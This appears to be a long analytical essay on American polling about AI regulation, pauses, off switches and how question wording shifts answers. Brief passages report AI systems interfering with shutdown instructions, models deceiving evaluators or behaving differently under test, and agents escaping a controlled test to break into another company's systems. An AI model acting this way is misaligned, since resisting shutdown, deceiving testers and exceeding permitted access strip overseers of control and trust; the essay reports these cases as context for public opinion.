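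Mentioning a drawback affects support more than the kind of rule does, but only in some question formats. In Iowa and Ohio, at least 85% supported government testing when asked about it on its own, but 67% chose "reasonable" safety measures when the alternative was putting innovation first with fewer rules. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development, and 86% still supported the rule. It asked people to support or oppose a single rule, whereas Bullfinch and Inquire made them choose between two courses. Respondents can accept "even if it slows down" with little thought when they have no alternative to consider. The 32-point difference between Quinnipiac's 86% and Bullfinch's 54% may also reflect wording and timing, because Quinnipiac asked about "independent" standards and Bullfinch about "government oversight", and a year of alarming news passed between the two polls.

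### What does the 86% for an off switch mean?

In the AI Policy Institute's most quoted result, 86% of respondents agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, while 6% disagreed. Unlike most of the institute's policy questions, this one included no opposing argument. It was also the last of three agree-or-disagree statements, and the first included the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control". People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably raised the 86% somewhat, and it is hard to think of a reason to disagree without being told of a drawback.

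Still, surveys with better samples also find that most Americans want AI kept under control. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, which used a probability panel, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People who share that goal may disagree about how to achieve it.

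AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges that the question about an "off switch" did not specify a mechanism, and describes three possibilities. Governments could control access to the specialised chips that powerful systems need. A company could cut off customers' access to a model or restrict what it can do. Or somebody could disconnect a data centre from the power supply or the network, which would stop only the copies running there.

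The word "guaranteed" makes an otherwise modest request demanding. The institute cites tests in which advanced models interfered with instructions to shut down, and notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. If a guarantee became a condition of release, the most powerful systems might have to stay off the market until researchers solved that problem. The 86% did not read this before answering, and some of them presumably assumed that shutting down an AI system was as simple as unplugging it.

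### What would count as proof?

Dana, the invented nurse, would answer yes to Bullfinch's question with drug trials in mind, where proof means evidence from many patients that a medicine does more good than harm. To a mathematician, proof means a demonstration without exceptions. A juror in a criminal trial wants to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and a busy shopper may want only a label showing that somebody checked. All four could answer yes but would disagree about which AI systems should be on sale.

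Testing can't provide proof in the mathematician's sense. Suppose that testers run a system n times and it never fails. If its true chance of failure on each run is p, the chance of n clean runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After n clean runs, the testers can be 95% confident only that the system fails less often than 3 times in n. Three million clean runs would support a claim of less than one failure in a million. A service that handled a billion requests a day could meet that claim and still fail nearly a thousand times daily. Whether that is safe depends on how harmful the failures are, which could range from bad recipes to working instructions for a bioweapon.

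Even this calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real use. People who want to misuse a system will look for requests that the testers never tried. Some models may also behave differently during a test. The AI Policy Institute cites research in which models deceived their evaluators.

The strictest reading of "prove" would probably keep every powerful general system off the market, including those that many respondents already use. A loose reading would allow most of them, since companies already test their models and publish reports on them. The 76% must include people who read the word each way, but nobody can tell from the results how many.

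The Maryland researchers came closest to asking about a definite standard. They told respondents that the government would run the test and check for violations of regulations, biased decisions and security vulnerabilities, but not how much bias would be too much. The other surveys' questions were less specific. Verasight's respondents would let the government block a system "found to pose a risk", but Verasight did not specify how much risk, and even cars and medicines pose some. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", without being told what a demonstration would involve.

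None of these questions covered what should happen if no system could pass. A pollster could ask those who favor requiring proof a follow-up question: if experts agreed that no test could rule out serious harm, should companies be free to release the system anyway, release it with limits on its use, or withhold it? The answers would separate people who want better testing from people who would accept an indefinite wait.

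### Who would judge?

More Americans want independent experts to test AI systems before release than want the government or the companies to do it. In a Gallup survey, 72% named independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies. These figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one.

Verasight asked who should settle disputes over AI safety, and offered only the government and the companies as choices. When the two disagree, 49% would generally give the government the final say, 16% would leave it to the companies, and 35% were not sure. In a particular case involving Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion on who should determine whether the model was safe, while 30% trusted the government more and 14% trusted Anthropic more. Far more people, 89%, supported independent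 review in the same survey than chose either side in these questions.

Trust in the government to judge AI safety also varies by party, but which party is more supportive depends on the question. By February 2026, Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal described in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The AI Policy Institute's question on the current administration's testing fits this pattern, with support from 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. But Democrats were more supportive of government-led standards in general, by 67% to 61%. Many Democrats may favour a federal regulator in principle but have less confidence in the current administration.

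Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*.

On 29 September, President Trump announced an agreement in which six technology companies promised to work with "independent auditors", which sounds like what 72% told Gallup they wanted. However, CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* explains that the agreement is voluntary and states no consequences for a company that ignores it. In June, the AI Policy Institute's respondents had preferred required review to voluntary review by almost three to one. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken after the announcement, over the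 six days to 5 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans still supported stricter government regulation.

### Is AI like a new medicine?

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults from an online pool of volunteers. It asked whether a federal agency should regulate the use of AI, and gave as a model the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which handles the approval of medicines and medical equipment. Seventy percent said yes, 21% said no, and 9% did not know.

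Monmouth University had put a similar question to 805 adults in January of that year and found only 55% in favour and 41% against. Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" is unlikely to explain the lower support, since it should have made people more nervous and so keener on regulation. The open letter calling for a pause came out between the two polls and may have raised support, and the samples came from different sources. A 15-point difference on nearly the same question is a reason not to treat the 70% as precise.

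Some people may take the comparison to the FDA to mean only that an agency should exist. Others may think of rules for hospitals and employers that use AI, because the question is about regulating its "use". Only those who focus on the word "approval" will imagine a company waiting for permission to release a model. Rethink Priorities itself says that concerns about the specific form of FDA-like regulation may have affected the answers, and warns that polls on such an unfamiliar subject may record opinions that people did not really hold.

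Regulating AI "like the FDA" could mean a demanding system or a fairly lenient one. A company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people, and then runs trials for a stated use. The agency approves the drug if its benefits outweigh its known risks for that use, without requiring proof of complete safety, and can withdraw approval if later evidence is bad. Many medical devices follow an easier route, where the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under that rule, an AI company could argue that its new model is much like its last one.

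The comparison with drugs only partly fits general AI systems. A drug treats a particular condition, while the same AI model may write a poem, advise a patient and look for flaws in a bank's software. Unlike a pill, a model can change after approval, because the company can update it every few weeks or connect it to new tools. Drug trials also mostly measure harm to patients, whereas the most serious fears about AI concern people who never chose to use it. These differences could justify a stricter process than the FDA's, or show that approving a single finished product is the wrong approach.

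Rethink Priorities' data suggest that support for an FDA-like agency does not depend much on fear of catastrophe. People who worried more about AI, or thought it more likely to cause human extinction, were more likely to support a pause. They also appeared more likely to support an FDA-like agency, but that estimate was too uncertain to rely on. Party affected support for the agency but not for a pause. Democrats were more favourable to the agency than Republicans or independents, which fits their higher ranking of the pharmaceutical model in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

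The AI Policy Institute asked about formal review both with and without the comparison to drugs, and overall support was similar, at 68% with the comparison and 65% without. Among Democrats, support was 76% with it and 64% without, while Republicans barely differed (64% and 66%). The 12-point difference among Democrats can't be attributed to the comparison, because the questions also differed in other ways. The version without the comparison attributed the idea to White House officials, which may have put Democrats off, and it asked whether people supported or opposed review instead of having them choose between two approaches.

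## How many Americans want to slow, pause or stop advanced AI?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By September, leaders of the companies that build the most powerful models were calling for slower development so that regulation could catch up.

Between 16 and 28 September, four polling organisations asked American adults about the pace of AI. In each poll, most people took the cautious side, with majorities of 55% to 77% where the pollsters published percentages. Far fewer, 30%, wanted a halt until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated, and very few wanted to stop AI completely.

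### The four polls

YouGov used its opt-in panel for the earliest of the four polls, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Ipsos interviewed people online for Reuters, whose report in The Straits Times doesn't explain how they were recruited. Quinnipiac University telephoned randomly selected adults for an AI poll in March, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, and presumably did the same in September. AP-NORC used its probability panel.

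Text in quotation marks in the table is the published wording, and the rest is paraphrase. The last two Quinnipiac answers come from an Arabic news report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample and stated margin | Recruitment | What respondents judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | Opt-in panel | What should happen to AI development | Slowing down preferred; "very few" for stopping AI completely |
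| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults, ±3 | Online, method not stated | Whether slowing down AI development would be good or bad | Good 55%; bad 13%; not sure or no answer 32% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Random telephone sample | Which option "comes closest" to their view of what AI companies in the US should do | "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" 30%; slow down for the same purpose 47%; continue at the current pace 14%; speed up 5% |
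| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Probability panel | The speed of AI development in the US | "Too fast" 64%; "about right" 27%; "too slow" 8% |

All four polls ended before President Trump announced the voluntary safety agreement of 29 September, so respondents could not have been reacting to it. That includes Quinnipiac's poll, although its results were published after the agreement and El Balad presents them as following it.

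### Why did 64% say "too fast" when only 55% said slowing down would be good?

AP-NORC asked people to judge how fast AI is moving now, while Reuters/Ipsos asked about changing that pace. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still doubt that a slowdown would help, perhaps because less careful companies would catch up.

The polls differ more in how many people took no side. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32% were not sure or didn't answer, compared with about 1% in AP-NORC's. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought slowing down would be good rises from 55% to 81% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll but barely changes in AP-NORC's, at 65%.

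Neither way of counting is right. AP-NORC's "about right" option is an easy answer for people without much of an opinion, and anyone who chooses it is counted as content with the present pace. Similar people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll may have said they were not sure.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked a similar question but let people answer "not sure". It found that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's "too fast" share was almost the same, and its other two answers were 14 points higher in total, which is roughly what would happen if unsure people chose one of those two answers. The surveys were seven months apart and used different panels, so this explanation is only plausible. Pew's result does show that a majority already thought AI was moving too fast months before the break-in became public.

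Some people favour a slowdown without thinking that AI is doing harm now. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of adults said slowing down would be good and 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, so at least 16% favoured a slowdown but did not call the present effect negative. They may expect worse from later systems or want more time to adapt. The poll also found that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, so at least 18% had that worry but did not say a slowdown would be good. They may have preferred stricter rules without a slowdown.

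The news could also have affected the answers by showing respondents that the industry itself favoured a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for one. If Ipsos asked about those reports before asking whether slowing down would be good, it told everyone in the sample about the companies' position. Deference to the companies probably doesn't explain much of the support, though. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 77% chose to slow down or stop, so at least 51% did both (74 + 77 − 100 = 51).

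### What did people choose from Quinnipiac's four options?

Quinnipiac's question is the most informative of the four because it offered both a halt and a slowdown, and respondents could choose only one option. In that poll, 47% chose the slowdown and 30% the halt. Another 19% wanted companies to continue at the current pace or go faster, and about 4% chose none of the four options. The poll's margin of error is ±3.5 points, which implies a margin of about 6 points on the gap between the top two answers, so the slowdown's 17-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

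In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but 30% chose to stop development. At least 43% of adults therefore had that concern and did not choose a halt. Even among the 38% who were "very concerned", at least a fifth must have chosen something else. Someone can believe that a technology might kill everyone and still want companies to keep building it, but more slowly, for example because they think the danger is remote or that a halt would not last.

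Another reason may be that people were more worried about misuse than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who mainly fears criminals and hostile governments might trust controls on who can use AI more than a halt to building new systems, because people could still misuse the existing ones.

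Some people who expected to benefit from AI also wanted its development to go slower. In all, 34% of adults thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives and 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, so at least 11% must have held both views (34 + 77 − 100).

Some people would accept a slower pace for the sake of safety standards but did not want it as a goal. Although 86% of adults supported independent safety standards even if they caused delay, only 77% chose to slow down or stop, so at least 9% must have supported the standards without choosing either slower option. This group would probably prefer standards that caused no delay.

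Quinnipiac, like most pollsters, didn't specify how much slower "slow down" means. It could mean releasing a company's next model a month late or spending five years on it. The 47% who chose it must include people with very different ideas of a reasonable pace, and some may want to go nearly as slowly as the 30% who would stop.

The phrase "powerful AI systems" is also vague. One respondent may have pictured the agents that broke into Hugging Face, while another may have pictured the chatbot on her phone.

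Respondents judged what companies "should do", not what the law should require. A halt agreed among the companies would satisfy the 30%, as would one imposed by Congress, though some of the 30% may oppose legislation. The question also doesn't show that people want companies to decide. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), technology companies came fourth among the bodies that adults thought should determine how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

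The answer options may have biased answers towards caution, because two were slower than the present pace and only one was faster. People who are unsure often avoid the ends of a list, and "slow down" looks moderate next to "stop". Quinnipiac could have tested this by offering some respondents a list with two faster options. Still, the effect would have to be very large to turn 77% against 19% into an even split.

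### Why don't 30% in 2026 and 64% in 2025 conflict?

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% of adults in its 2025 survey wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. A year later, after a summer of alarming news, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that support for a halt fell by more than half.

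Most of the gap could come from how many answers each survey allowed. The Future of Life Institute let respondents support several approaches at once, so its figure includes everyone who finds a pause acceptable. Quinnipiac's respondents could pick only one, so its figure includes only those who like a pause best.

Dana, the invented nurse, shows how this happens. She objects to a six-month pause because it is too short to be useful. That objection does not apply to a pause that lasts until safety is proven, so she might well have told the Future of Life Institute that she supported one. Offered Quinnipiac's list, she would choose slowing AI down. Without changing her mind, she would count towards the 64% but not the 30%.

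For support for a pause to reach 64%, 72% of the people who chose to slow down would have to be like Dana. This assumes that all of Quinnipiac's 30% would also support a pause if asked about it separately, and that nobody who wanted to continue or speed up would. The remaining 34% of adults would then have to come from the 47% who chose to slow down.

The 72% needed to reconcile the two polls is realistic. In the 2025 survey, 73% of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and between 37% and 64% must have supported both that and an immediate pause. So between 51% and 88% of those who supported slow development also supported a pause, and 72% is near the middle of that range.

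Another poll from the same month as Quinnipiac's is also evidence against a collapse in support. In September 2026, more than two-thirds of likely voters told Data for Progress that they agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. Evidently, large majorities could still support a pause when people judged one proposal on its own.

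The conditions also differ. The Future of Life Institute's "proven to be safe" requires showing that the systems are safe, whereas Quinnipiac's "until their safety can be evaluated" literally requires only a way to test them. If researchers developed a reliable test and a new model failed it, Quinnipiac's condition would be met but the Future of Life Institute's would not. Most respondents probably assumed that a failed evaluation would keep the halt in place, but those who took the words literally were considering a much weaker condition. Quinnipiac's wording may have raised support because a weaker condition is easier to accept, or lowered it because people who think companies can already evaluate their systems would see no reason to stop.

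The other 64% figure from 2025, the share opposed to developing superhuman AI now, is even easier to reconcile with Quinnipiac's result, because a person could want companies to keep improving today's models slowly but never build a superhuman one.

Opinion may still have changed between the two surveys. The calculation shows only that the results are compatible with no change at all.

### What does "until" add?

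CBS's finding that very few people would stop AI completely seems to conflict with Quinnipiac's 30%, especially since the two polls were only about a week apart. Two differences in wording probably explain much of the gap. Stopping "AI" completely could include spam filters and software that reads X-rays, while Quinnipiac asked only about developing powerful systems. Quinnipiac's halt would also end once a condition was met. CBS suggests that few people want to stop AI because they expect medical breakthroughs and think the country has to compete. Under a conditional halt, they would have to put off those benefits but not give them up.

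CBS's result is more trustworthy than many from opt-in panels because respondents chose between several courses of action, so careless ones couldn't just answer yes. If they picked at random instead, they would make rare answers look more common than they are. The true share who would stop AI completely may therefore be even smaller than YouGov measured.

Responses to other questions about stopping AI help show how much the condition matters. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters several such questions in June 2026. When it asked a similar question in January 2025, 48% preferred banning the development of more powerful systems to having no regulation, and 18% preferred no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

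| Survey | What would stop | Until when | Alternative offered | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Building AI smarter than humans | Companies can show that they can control it | Disagreeing | 82% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Developing advanced AI | It is proven safe | Opposing | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Building more powerful systems | Research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
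| AI Policy Institute, January 2025, in Transformer | Developing more powerful systems | No condition mentioned | No regulation | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Developing powerful systems | Their safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, continuing or speeding up | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Building more powerful systems | Research proves them safe | Mandatory safeguards | 21% |
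| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | AI, "completely" | No condition mentioned | Slowing down | "Very few" |

Support for a conditional halt ranges from 21% to 82%, so adding a condition doesn't guarantee a majority. The alternative offered to respondents seems to matter more. Support for the AI Policy Institute's conditional ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory safeguards than when it was no regulation. Quinnipiac's 30% belongs with the lower figures because its poll also offered a moderate alternative.

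The two questions in which the alternative was no regulation come closest to isolating the effect of the "until" condition. Support was 15 points higher with the condition, but the surveys were seventeen months apart and the later one sampled only likely voters, so the condition itself may have added less or more than 15 points.

The Future of Life Institute's survey provides a better comparison because the same people chose between a permanent and a conditional ban on the same kind of AI. Adding those who chose the conditional answer to those who said "never" raises the share opposed to development now from 30% to 64% for superhuman AI, and from 17% to 57% for expert-level AI. The condition seems to attract more people when the technology is more familiar and its benefits are easier to imagine. However, the figures do not show how people who chose the conditional answer would have responded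 without it. Some might have said "never", while others might have accepted normal development.

The word "until" can also persuade people by what it implies. A respondent who hears that companies should stop "until their safety can be evaluated" may reasonably infer that nobody can evaluate it now. Many people will have had no opinion on that before the survey, but once they accept it, stopping seems the obvious choice.

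Quinnipiac did not offer a permanent ban as an option. The closest choice was the conditional halt, so the 30% who chose it include both people who are waiting for an evaluation and people whom no evaluation would satisfy. The CBS result suggests that few people want a permanent ban on AI as a whole, but more could want one on the most powerful systems.

### What can't a comparison of these polls settle?

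When two polls differ in sample, date and wording, nobody can tell how much each difference affected the results. The September polls reduce this problem a little, because YouGov and Ipsos interviewed people in the same week, and Quinnipiac and AP-NORC both did so a week later.

The second pair is more useful because both pollsters also recruited people at random. Still, 77% told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop, while 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Chance is unlikely to explain this 13-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 4 points, and little could have changed in a day.

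The remaining possible explanations are the questions and how the interviews were conducted. Quinnipiac gave respondents a reason to slow down, which was to evaluate safety, and AP-NORC did not. Someone who thinks the pace is about right might still accept a slower one for that reason. Quinnipiac's respondents presumably all spoke to an interviewer, while many of AP-NORC's answered online, and people may be less willing to sound reckless when another person is listening. Earlier questions could also matter. Quinnipiac's release begins with the threat to human survival and covers the pace of development near the end. If the interviews followed the same order, respondents had been thinking about that threat shortly before they answered the question about pace.

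Another difference, which weighting cannot correct, is that Quinnipiac and AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States, while Reuters/Ipsos seems to have asked about AI development in general. Someone who would welcome a worldwide slowdown, but fears that America would fall behind if it slowed down alone, could call slowing down a good thing in one poll and choose to keep the current pace in another.

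## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

Polls by different companies differ in many ways besides wording, so comparing them can't show how much the wording matters. A split-sample experiment is a better method. Pollsters randomly assign each respondent one version of the question, so a clear difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the wording.

YouGov tested the effect of wording in April 2023 by randomly assigning 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

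- The plain version asked only whether respondents would support or oppose the pause: 57% supported it and 22% opposed it.
- The supporters' version first mentioned an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders, who feared "profound risks to society and humanity": 61% supported the pause and 19% opposed it.
- The balanced version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits": 60% supported the pause and 20% opposed it.

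AI Impacts gives 58% and 23% for the plain version, which is probably a matter of rounding.

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. That may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Each group had about 333 people, so the margin of error on the difference between the plain and supporters' versions is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 points.

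Support was 4 points higher among people whose question mentioned the letter, but the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points. Mentioning the letter could have lowered support by as much as about 3 points or raised it by as much as about 11. YouGov would have needed about 1,200 people in each group to bring the margin down to 4 points.

The margin of error can be used this way even though YouGov's panel is opt-in, because it covers only the chance involved in sorting respondents into groups, and YouGov controlled the sorting. It doesn't show whether people outside the panel would react the same way.

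The supporters' version also changed several things at once, so the 4-point difference is their combined effect. Respondents learnt who wanted the pause, how many of them there were, what they feared, and that the pause would be worldwide and cover "large-scale" systems. Support from "technology leaders" may not persuade many people anyway, given how few Americans trust the people who run AI companies.

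The balanced version still favored the supporters. It described them as more than a thousand leaders but gave no number or profession for the critics. Support might have dropped by more than one point if the critics had sounded equally impressive.

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, later asked about a pause with each side's case presented alone. The questions were in a supplement to AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), its survey tracking American views of AI. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that 1,099 adults answered the supplement between May and July 2023. One question repeated YouGov's version giving the supporters' case. Another mentioned only the critics and the benefits they expected from AI research. Support for the pause was 69% with the supporters' case and 66% with the critics' case (Anthis, Pauketat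 and colleagues, 2024). The difference is small, considering that the two descriptions favoured opposite sides. However, the same people seem to have answered both questions, and those who had just supported a pause may not have wanted to contradict themselves.

### The same words, different results

YouGov had first used the supporters' version on 3 April 2023, a few days before the experiment, and found 69% of 20,810 adults in favour (YouGov, 2023). With the same wording, support was 61% in the experiment of 7–11 April and 69% in the AIMS supplement that summer. Between YouGov's two polls, support fell by 8 points and opposition rose from 13% to 19%. The fall in support has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

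The questions asked before the one about a pause could explain the difference in support. In the first poll, which had three questions, YouGov asked about the pause after asking whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In the second poll, respondents had already considered whether AI would end the human race. Support was lower in the second poll, although one would expect that question to make a pause more attractive.

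AI may have seemed less urgent in the second poll because respondents also considered eight other threats to humanity. More of them were concerned about nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change than about AI. But the second poll also sampled only citizens and took place after some of the excitement about the letter had passed. YouGov did not randomise the order of the questions, so we can't tell how much each of these differences mattered.

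The reordering had no visible effect on another answer. In both polls, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov had changed the order because social media users and journalists suspected that talk of "profound risks" had frightened people before they reached the question about extinction. The unchanged figure makes that suspicion less plausible, though the changes could have cancelled each other out.

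Polls with identical wording can differ by 8 points, so a gap of that size between differently worded polls is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

### What does a neutral answer do?

Rethink Priorities repeated the pause question later that month with 2,444 adults, but toned down the wording to limit demand effects, in which respondents guess what answer the researchers hope for and give it. "More than 1,000" technology leaders became "some", and the opposing view came from "other technology leaders" instead of anonymous critics. From the responses, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimate that 51% of Americans supported the pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

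The neutral answer alone doesn't easily explain the 9-point drop in support from YouGov's balanced version. Some people who lean only slightly towards or against a pause will pick that side if the only other choices are the opposite side and being unsure, but will choose a neutral answer if there is one. Adding a neutral answer should therefore reduce both support and opposition, yet opposition grew by 5 points, from 20% to 25%.

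The share taking no side was also similar in the two polls. In YouGov's balanced version, 20% neither supported nor opposed the pause, and in the Rethink Priorities poll 24% were neutral or didn't know. Perhaps most of the people who chose the neutral answer would have told YouGov they were unsure.

Something else must have raised opposition. The stronger description of the critics is a plausible cause, since it told respondents that people in the industry disagreed with each other. The samples also differed. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online pool of volunteers, and used a statistical model to estimate what the whole population would say. Identical wording produced an 8-point difference, so the 9-point difference may have little to do with either the cue or the neutral answer.

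Many more people may choose the middle answer when a question offers fewer gradations on either side of it. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 9% said more good, 41% more harm, and 46% equal amounts. When Elsey and Moss offered more gradations of good and harm, 48% leaned towards good, 31% leaned towards harm, and 19% chose the middle.

Dana, the invented nurse, might think that AI will do slightly more good than harm. Given only a few answers, she would probably say "equal", because "more good" sounds too enthusiastic. A longer list would let her express her slight preference, so her answer would move from the middle to the favourable side without her changing her mind.

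The longer list can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 27 points lost by the middle answer had gone to the favourable side, that side would have grown from 9% to only 36%, and Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" probably made some people less favourable, as Elsey and Moss suggest, and Prolific's volunteers may like technology more than Monmouth's respondents.

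### How many people agree with anything?

The standard way to measure acquiescence is to ask whether people agree with a statement and with its opposite. In one such pair from the AIMS survey, 71% agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and 37% agreed with the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support", for a total of 108%.

Suppose that a share s of people really support such regulation and everyone else opposes it. Suppose also that the pull to agree adds the same number of points, b, to both results. Then

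71 = s + b

37 = (100 − s) + b.

Adding the two equations gives 108 = 100 + 2b, so b is 4 and s is 67. On these assumptions, 67% of people with an opinion wanted regulation that slows AI, and acquiescence raised the measured figure to 71%.

This calculation works only if everyone counted took a side. Anthis and colleagues, discussing the AIMS questions on moral concern, describe a six-point scale of agreement and disagreement with no midpoint, plus a separate "no opinion" option. The published percentages leave out people with no opinion, so everyone counted in calculating the 71% and the 37% either agreed or disagreed. The two groups may differ slightly, because someone could have an opinion on one statement but not the other.

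It is harder to defend the assumption of an equal pull. Acquiescence can only change the answers of people who would otherwise have disagreed, and more people would have disagreed with the unpopular statement. A more realistic model has a fraction a of respondents who agree with everything, while the rest answer truthfully:

0.71 = a + (1 − a)s

0.37 = a + (1 − a)(1 − s).

The sum is now 1 + a = 1.08, so 8% of respondents agree with everything. Of the other 92%, about 68% (0.63 / 0.92) support the regulation, so the answer hardly changes.

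The same people must have rated both statements, because Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, combined each respondent's two ratings with a third to make a single score. So at least 8% agreed with both statements, provided that the same people had opinions on both.

Not all of them need have been agreeing out of habit. The two sentences differ in one word, and a person reading quickly could miss it. Suppose nobody acquiesced and true support was 71%, but a fraction m of respondents read "oppose" as "support". Then

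0.37 = 0.29(1 − m) + 0.71m,

which gives an m of about 19%. One careless reader in five would produce the same result as 8% who agree with everything. In that case the 71% would need no correction.

The average ratings show a similar inconsistency. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), Bullock and colleagues report an average of 4.90 for the supportive statement and 3.40 for the opposing one. Consistent answers would add up to 8, but these add up to 8.30. Splitting the excess equally between the two statements lowers the supportive average to 4.75, which is mild support given the scale's midpoint of 4.

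Bullock and colleagues partly corrected for respondents' tendency to agree with statements by reversing the ratings of the opposing statement before averaging. They couldn't do this for bans, because all three statements about bans began "I support". Subtracting the same 0.15 from the average rating for a ban on artificial general intelligence "that is smarter than humans" would lower it from 4.66 to 4.51, which is still on the supportive side of the scale.

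The survey checked whether respondents were paying attention by instructing them to answer "Agree", so a person who was agreeing with every statement would have passed.

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults about a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Each person said both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, and the researchers varied which question came first. They found that 59% agreed and 58% supported it, so the word "agree" seems to attract almost no more assent than "support", though both wordings encourage a yes. The other answers differed more. While 26% disagreed, only 22% opposed the statement, and the neutral share was 12% for agreement and 18% for support.

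Respondents who agree with everything inflate support for unpopular positions more than for popular ones. If they made up 8% of the AI Policy Institute's sample, excluding them would lower support for an "off switch" only from 86% to about 85%. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 39% of the least informed respondents supported unrestricted AI development, and the same correction would reduce that to about 34%. A group with many careless respondents could need a larger correction, and the share who agree with everything will also vary between panels.

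### Does the name matter?

In 2018, GovAI asked people whether they agreed that the technology "requires careful management", calling it "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" to test whether the term affected their answers. Overall, 83% agreed, with no significant difference between the three terms.

This is reassuring about the word "robots", which has a long history in films about machine uprisings. But almost everybody can agree that a powerful technology needs careful management, and when 83% already do, an alarming word can't raise that figure much. The same three terms might have produced different answers to a question about a ban.

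The terms for more advanced AI are less familiar, and people seem unsure what they mean. In the AIMS supplement, Pauketat and colleagues asked when the first "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence" would be created, leaving the terms undefined to see how people would interpret them. The median guesses were two years for general intelligence and five years for each of the others, and about a quarter of respondents thought that superintelligence already existed. Someone who thinks it already exists will take a ban on developing it to mean stopping work on systems now in use.

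Most pollsters who ask about superintelligence describe it first, which reduces that confusion but makes the effect of the name harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute's survey found 7 points more opposition to developing superhuman AI than to developing expert-level AI under current conditions, but the two descriptions deliberately differed in much more than the name. To isolate the effect of the word "superintelligence", a pollster would have to give everyone the same description and change only the label.

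Descriptions can also make AI sound more or less like a person. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed participants before and after they read briefing material about AI that used different amounts of human-like language. The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Most of these are beliefs about AI, which could change without changing a person's view of a pause or a ban.

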